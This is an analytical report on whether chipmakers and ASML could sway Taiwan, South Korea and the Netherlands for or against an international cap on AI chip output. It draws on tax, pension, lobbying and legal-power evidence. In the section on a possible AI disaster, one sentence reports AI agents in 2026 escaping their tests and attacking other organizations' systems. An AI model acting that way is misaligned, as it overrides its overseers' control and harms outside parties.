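ASML and the Dutch government both want the company to grow in the Netherlands. In 2024, when ASML was considering expanding abroad, the government promised about €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid in the Eindhoven region. Fouquet said later that year that he no longer planned to expand abroad, though Bits&Chips reported that he still worried about possible limits on immigration. ASML recruits many of its engineers from other countries, so a stricter immigration policy could slow its production.

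### Japan

All four companies depend on Japanese suppliers. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for EUV lithography and develop the pattern afterwards. Lasertec makes inspection tools for EUV masks, the plates that carry the pattern. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical supply the light-sensitive chemicals. Shin-Etsu and Sumco supply blank wafers, and Ajinomoto supplies an insulating film used in packaging processors. Disco's grinding machines thin the memory chips that go into HBM. A state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024, which gives the Japanese government an unusually direct interest in that company. The government's AI policy is mainly about getting people to use AI more. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, opened a council to speed up the use of AI across society. The Japanese prime minister's office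 (2026), in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, records that he also asked for a review of the AI law and a stronger AI safety institute, but left most of the work on AI governance until the new year. His published remarks don't mention the slowdown call.

### The larger disputes are with other governments

The most serious disputes are over trade, but in those the companies and their home governments are usually on the same side, against the US government. Location causes real disagreement only in Taiwan. ASML has a separate complaint about the AI Act, aimed more at the EU than at the Dutch government.

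None of the three governments has asked its companies to produce less, but the governments and companies want growth for somewhat different reasons. The companies want sales, wherever the customer is, while the governments also want computing power in their own countries so that foreign companies can't cut them off from AI. Lin complained that his ministry had no more than 100 GPUs, while the electronics maker Foxconn planned to install 10,000 in Taiwan. The Dutch cabinet will set out early in 2027 how much computing power the country needs. In 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and Korean companies, including Samsung and SK Group.

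If chips remain scarce, these aims could conflict. A government might want its chipmakers to favour customers at home, but the companies have signed long contracts with American data-centre owners. Fouquet would probably object to Dutch officials directing chip supplies, as he did when Brussels proposed it.

The governments could also change their positions faster than the companies could change their factories. Bae and the speakers at the Korean seminar argued that South Korea shouldn't slow down while others kept going. Nieuws.nl's *Topman Anthropic waarschuwt voor te snelle ontwikkeling AI* (2026) reports that by 30 November Anthropic had postponed the launch of its next model. One delayed launch is far from a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic's rivals may release theirs first. But if more of the leading developers held back, Bae would have less reason to fear falling behind, while Samsung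 and SK Hynix would still have the same factories to fill.

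## Could the companies lead or block national consent to a cap?

National consent to an output cap means that a government agrees to be bound by the cap and to enforce it at home. Companies can't give that consent, so TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML could lead or block it only by influencing their governments. They have several ways to do that, and Taiwan's government has the most to lose by ignoring TSMC. But none of the four companies has yet permanently stopped an export control that Washington pushed hard for.

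### Where the companies' influence comes from

Taiwan depends unusually heavily on TSMC. The company made up more than 42% of the island's benchmark share index in May 2026, according to News First's *Taiwan Market Rises Ahead of India as TSMC Gains* (2026). In April, the financial regulator raised the maximum share of assets that a domestic fund can hold in a single large stock from 10% to 25%. Only TSMC is large enough to qualify for the higher limit, Taipei Times reports. If a cap hurt TSMC's share price, ordinary savers would quickly lose money.

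TSMC paid NT$55 billion in corporate income tax in 2021, about 8.4% of Taiwan's total, Taipei Times (2022) reported. For 2024 it reported paying NT$202 billion in tax worldwide, nearly 95% of it in Taiwan, according to *TSMC reports US$6.63 billion in global tax payments for 2024* (Chen and Hsiao). The tax expense in TSMC's accounts rose another 39% in 2025, so its share of Taiwan's corporate income tax is probably well above the 2021 figure.

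Estimates of its share of the whole economy are rougher. A March 2025 commentary in Taipei Times put the chip industry at 18% of Taiwan's GDP and 60% of its exports, and TSMC at 5–6% of GDP. The 18% figure compares the industry's sales with GDP, which overstates its importance. The 60% probably includes servers and other electronics, since chips alone were closer to a third of exports. The TSMC estimate looks too low, because the company's pre-tax profit alone was almost 6% of GDP in 2024, and its contribution to GDP also includes wages.

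Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, before the present boom. South Koreans also own shares in the chipmakers through their pensions. In April 2026 the National Pension Service held 7.8% of Samsung and 8.1% of SK Hynix, according to Asia Business Daily's *If You Had Followed Just a Year Ago, You'd Be Rich* (2026). The two stakes were worth about 154 trillion won, more than two-fifths of the fund's holdings in companies where it owns over 5%. At those values, the share-price falls on the first trading day after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown would have cost the fund about 7.7 trillion won.

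The heads of the two groups have also benefited personally from the groups' economic importance. South Korean presidents pardoned SK's Chey Tae-won in 2015 and Samsung's Lee Jae-yong in 2022, after convictions for embezzlement and bribery. Both governments justified the pardons partly on economic grounds.

ASML is smaller relative to its home economy than TSMC is. Its 2025 sales equaled a little under 3% of Dutch GDP, while TSMC's 2024 sales equaled about 12% of Taiwan's.

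**Technical knowledge.** To set a cap, a government would need facts that the companies hold, such as how many of TSMC's wafers become accelerators or how much faster an upgrade makes an ASML machine. This advantage is hard to quantify, but governments already rely on the industry for much simpler facts. Taiwan's economics ministry, for example, learned from the companies that demand for AI was still strong. An official who depends on TSMC's figures would struggle to dispute a claim by the company that a quota was unworkable. Customers could supply some of the missing facts, since Nvidia knows how many processors it receives.

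**Lobbying.** ASML spent €1.77 million on trade associations and similar bodies in 2025. It takes in about that much in sales every half hour, so this spending is a poor measure of its influence. Access to politicians probably matters more. Fouquet belongs to a group of chief executives that meets the president of the European Commission. One of TSMC's independent directors, Chuan Lin, is a former premier of Taiwan and a senior adviser to its president. A government could also use such contacts to prepare a company for a cap.

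A company that can choose between countries can seek better terms from each by threatening to invest elsewhere. TSMC's *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026) record that it expands abroad according to its customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support". Governments can also use a company's investments to bargain with each other. In January 2026, several foreign news outlets reported that Taiwan had negotiated a cut in the basic US tariff on its goods from 20% to 15% in exchange for TSMC's expansion in the US, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

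An international cap would make this threat much weaker, because a chip made in Arizona would count towards a quota just as one made in Taiwan would. Moving would help a company only if some country outside the agreement had enough engineers, suppliers and electricity to host it.

### How ASML won €2.5 billion of public spending

ASML successfully pressured the Dutch government in 2024 by raising the prospect of growing elsewhere. After populist parties did well in the Dutch election of November 2023, parliament planned to end a tax break for skilled migrants, whom ASML needs. The company also complained that the government had neglected roads, housing and the electricity grid around Eindhoven. In March 2024 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, made these complaints public and "shocked the Dutch government into action", according to Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving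 infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024).

The government had reason to worry about companies leaving. Shell and Unilever had moved their headquarters to London after an earlier cabinet broke a promise to scrap a dividend tax, and more than a dozen large Dutch companies told Reuters that month they were considering moving operations abroad. The cabinet worked on a plan in secret and negotiated with ASML and NXP, another Dutch chip company, according to Cursor's *Cabinet invests 450 million euros in technical talent for Eindhoven region*.

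On 28 March it announced "Project Beethoven", a package of €2.51 billion. The largest items in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024) were:

- €1.06 billion for roads, public transport and other infrastructure, of which the region paid about a third
- €450 million by the end of 2030 to train more engineers and technicians, and €80 million a year after that
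- €425 million towards nearly 20,000 homes, on top of 45,000 already planned

Most of these items also benefit other people who live and work near Eindhoven, and none is a payment to ASML. In return, the government said it "expects" ASML to keep investing and to keep its legal and tax base in the Netherlands. ASML made no such promise that day. It replied that it was deciding where to grow, not whether to stay. By the autumn, however, Fouquet had ruled out expanding abroad. The government kept some leverage too, because it had based the package on the industry's investment plans and reserved the right to adjust its spending if those plans changed.

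Beethoven is good evidence that ASML can get Dutch governments to pay for growth. Houtzager (2024), in *Project Beethoven*, calls the response "an unprecedented industrial policy". But Beethoven is weak evidence that ASML could veto a cap, because the company and the government already both wanted growth. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) had told parliament three months earlier that it was working with the industry to expand Dutch chip companies' share of the world market.

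When the Dutch government and ASML disagreed, the government prevailed. Chinese companies bought 46% of the systems ASML sold in the third quarter of 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government pledges $2.7bn investment package to stop ASML fleeing the country*. The government still tightened its controls on sales to China shortly before Project Beethoven, its investment package to keep ASML in the country, and again less than six months after it.

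### What governments can order the companies to do

The Dutch government has already taken control of a chip company's decisions against its owner's wishes. Nexperia, in Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act. He cited serious failures in how Nexperia was run and the danger that Europe would lose its technology and production. The order let him block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe, while normal production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

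Shortly afterwards, a Dutch court that handles company disputes suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and placed Wingtech's shares under independent management. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers ran short of chips. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called China's steps to restore supplies "a show of goodwill".

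The Dutch government's suspension of its takeover order did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures stayed in force, although Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* reported that it did. The measures could last until August 2029, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). Wingtech has since sued Nexperia in China for about €1 billion. It is also seeking $8 billion from the Dutch government, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, though lawyers doubt that it will get that much. By November 2026, court-appointed officials were looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

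Karremans backed down because of pressure from Beijing, and Wingtech's own objections seem to have mattered much less. China would have little reason to cut off supplies again over a cap it had signed, but if it stayed out, it could do so in response to Dutch enforcement.

The law Karremans used on Nexperia is poorly suited to reducing a company's output, and he did not try to use it that way. The original text in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952) lets a minister forbid a company to process goods without a permit, but only to keep goods available in case of war or a related emergency. Using the law to make chip machines scarcer would reverse its purpose, and a court would probably object. The 1952 text also requires the state to compensate owners for losses.

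Other Dutch laws for shortages have the same aim. *Bevoegdhedenschema 9* (Ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025), a handbook on crisis powers, lists requisitioning, rationing, bans on hoarding and orders to produce, but no power to cap output. It also lists export restrictions, which the government can impose by decree without an emergency.

Export restrictions come closest to a cap, because these companies sell most of their AI-related products abroad. The EU accounts for only 1% of ASML's EUV sales (Blackman, *ASML's warning for Europe*), so a limit on the total number of EUV machines exported from the EU would cap nearly all of ASML's EUV output. South Korea could do something similar with high-bandwidth memory, since Samsung and SK Hynix send much of it to Taiwan for packaging. South Korean trade law lets the government restrict exports to meet treaty duties on international peace and security.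 World Trade Organization rules generally forbid limits on export quantities, but governments can claim a security exception.

Owning shares gives a government much less control. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns 6.38% of TSMC and has one of the ten seats on its board, while independent directors have seven. All directors must act in the company's interest, so the fund's representative couldn't order a cut in output and would probably lose a vote on one. The stake also gives the government a reason to oppose a cap, since it was worth more than NT$3 trillion in February 2026, based on the TSMC market value of NT$50.95 trillion reported by Chung and Huang.

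South Korea's pension fund has no better means of limiting output. SK Square, another SK company, owns about 20% of SK Hynix, a much larger stake than the fund's, according to Asia Business Daily's *NPS Sweeps Up This Stock After Selling 960 Billion Won*. Korean rules also let large investors file simpler reports only if they aren't trying to influence management, according to the financial regulator (FSC, 2026). Politicians have good reason to be careful with the fund's votes. In 2015 the fund backed a merger of two Samsung companies that strengthened Lee Jae-yong's control of the group, and a court later jailed the former welfare minister who had pressured it to do so.

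| Existing power | Could it lawfully limit total output? |
|---|---|
| Dutch export licences | Nearly, for ASML, if the government could justify the limit on security grounds |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Probably not; its purpose is to keep goods available |
| Dutch rationing and production orders | No; they share out scarce goods or increase supply |
| Taiwanese export licences | Partly; they could limit chips leaving Taiwan, but not chips TSMC makes in Arizona |
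| Taiwanese limits on investment abroad | No; they affect where TSMC produces |
| South Korean export licences | Partly; they could limit memory leaving South Korea, but not memory made in China |
| Taiwan's stake in TSMC | No |
| The South Korean pension fund's stakes | No |

A new law to carry out the treaty would be much clearer than stretching any of these powers. Europe has limited an industry's output before. From 1980 to 1988, during a steel glut, the European Commission set binding production quotas for each steelmaker under a treaty that has since expired. A new law on chips would probably need a vote in each parliament, giving the companies another chance to oppose the cap or ask for changes.

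### Do export controls show that the companies have no veto?

The companies don't seem to have a veto over restrictions on their business, because they would probably have used it against export controls. Those controls went ahead under American pressure, and the companies complied after winning little more than delays and softer terms.

However, American pressure explains much of this record. If Washington wanted a cap, it could press the same governments with the same tools, such as control over the American technology in ASML's machines, licences for the Korean factories in China, and tariffs. The three governments would almost certainly refuse a cap that Washington opposed, whatever their companies thought. Donald Trump has dismissed the call for a slowdown, so the companies currently have little need to block a cap themselves.

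A cap would also threaten far more revenue than export controls have, because the companies couldn't turn to other customers, so they would probably fight it harder. ASML opposes a full ban on servicing machines in China, and halving its machine sales worldwide would cost it more than twice as much revenue as that ban would.

The companies would also have more allies against a cap. TSMC supports about 1,600 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the commentary in Taipei Times, and pension savers and data centre owners would also lose money under a cap. ASML won billions of euros within a month of complaining publicly about a tax break and crowded infrastructure, and it would have a much stronger reason to complain if a cap threatened its growth worldwide.

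The governments would share many of these losses. When Taiwan's stock market fell in 2025, a state fund bought shares to support it and made more than three-quarters of its profit on TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC helps stabilization fund net NT$7.7 billion in market intervention*. A government with this much at stake might reject a cap before TSMC asked it to. That would look like a company veto, but to reverse it, negotiators would have to win over TSMC and also offer the government something for the lost tax revenue and growth.

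The companies may find it easier to weaken a cap than to block one. They could ask their governments to exempt certain chips or to start the limit later. They could also supply optimistic production forecasts, and if negotiators used these to set the quotas, the cap might exceed what the factories could make. Such a cap would not affect the supply of accelerators, even if every government consented to it and every company complied.

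### What could persuade a company to accept a cap?

Governments imposed export controls without any of the four companies asking for them, and could agree to a cap the same way. But a company that accepted the cap would make it easier to enforce, because inspectors would need its records and its engineers' help. The company could also reassure legislators that the cap was workable.

DuPont, the world's biggest producer of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support a global limit on its own product. It opposed strict rules for years but backed international limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol. In 1988, after new scientific evidence of ozone damage, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Unlike chipmakers, it expected to sell substitutes for the product being limited. It also preferred limits on all producers to American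 rules that would bind it alone, and chipmakers might well share that preference.

**Equal limits on rivals** would probably do the most to reduce the companies' resistance. In 1987, under American pressure over cheap exports, Japan's trade ministry asked the country's memory makers to cut production. Prices rose sharply over the following year, partly because of strong demand, and the Japanese companies profited. So did Samsung, a newcomer outside the arrangement, which later overtook them. Under a cap today, Samsung would be one of the established companies and China's CXMT would be the newcomer.

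Companies would still disagree about what "equal" means. TSMC's foundry sales in 2025 were $122.5 billion and Samsung's were $12.6 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). If governments based quotas on past output, TSMC could keep its lead without competing for it, and Samsung would remain a distant second.

**Compensation** would be expensive. If a cap halved ASML's machine sales, the company would lose about €2.4 billion of gross profit each quarter at its current margin, nearly as much as the entire Beethoven package. Governments could raise some of the money by auctioning quotas, but chipmakers would then have to pay for permission to use their own factories. Governments could spend less by compensating companies only for factories and machines ordered before the agreement.

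**Guaranteed prices** would appeal most to the memory makers, which have lost money in every serious glut. SK Hynix already has price floors in its long-term contracts, and a treaty could extend this protection to the rest of its output under a cap, at the buyers' expense. TSMC needs a guarantee less because few of its customers could go elsewhere, and ASML would need guaranteed orders more than guaranteed prices.

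**Requests from customers** would carry weight if they came with smaller orders. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and the cloud companies they supply. If those companies cut their forecasts, TSMC would build less without any government telling it to. A letter from Amodei asking for restraint would have much less effect while the industry kept ordering chips. Most developers also buy their chips through companies that disagree with them. Nvidia has replaced Apple as TSMC's largest customer, according to the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*. Nvidia's chief executive rejects the case for slowing down.

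**An AI disaster** that killed many people could change what the public demands, and might lead governments to propose limits on chip output. The cases in 2026 of AI agents escaping their tests and attacking other organizations' systems didn't lead any of the three governments to do so. After a disaster, chip companies would have to explain why they were still supplying those responsible. A company that feared a total ban could prefer a cap, particularly one it had helped to design. This is speculation, though, and a government could also respond by tightening the rules on AI models and leaving chip production alone.

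### Which company would resist most?

None of the four has said what it would do, so this ranking is an inference from their businesses and past behaviour. It assumes a cap on finished accelerators that also covers China.

| Rank | Company | Why it would resist | What might soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most resistance) | ASML | Customers buy most of its machines to expand, and a cap on chips would weaken its power to raise prices | Guaranteed orders, or a limit on machines instead of chips |
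| 2 | SK Hynix | It sells little besides memory and has promised future output to AI customers | Equal limits on Samsung, Micron and CXMT; price floors |
| 3 | Samsung | Its chip division earns most of its profit, and quotas based on past sales would hold back its foundry | Room for its foundry to grow; ordinary memory left uncapped |
| 4 (least resistance) | TSMC | It would have to pay for new factories that it couldn't fill with accelerators | Quotas based on past output; freedom to make phone chips and raise prices |

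ASML's position at the top of the ranking is the most secure, because it would lose the most relative to its plans and already campaigns openly against rules it dislikes. It might drop below SK Hynix if governments capped EUV machines instead of chips.

It is less certain which of the two Korean companies would resist a cap more. Samsung has phones, appliances and a foundry to fall back on, but it also has more political influence in South Korea than SK Hynix. If quotas gave Samsung's foundry no room to grow, it could easily resist more than SK Hynix, which would at least keep its strong position in high-bandwidth memory.

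TSMC is the least likely of the four to oppose a cap, because it might earn more under one and already builds less capacity than its customers want. It has also stayed out of public fights over export controls. But if it did object, it would probably have more influence over its government than the others would over theirs, since Taiwan's savings and tax revenue depend so heavily on it. ASML would object more loudly, but the Dutch government has already overruled it several times.
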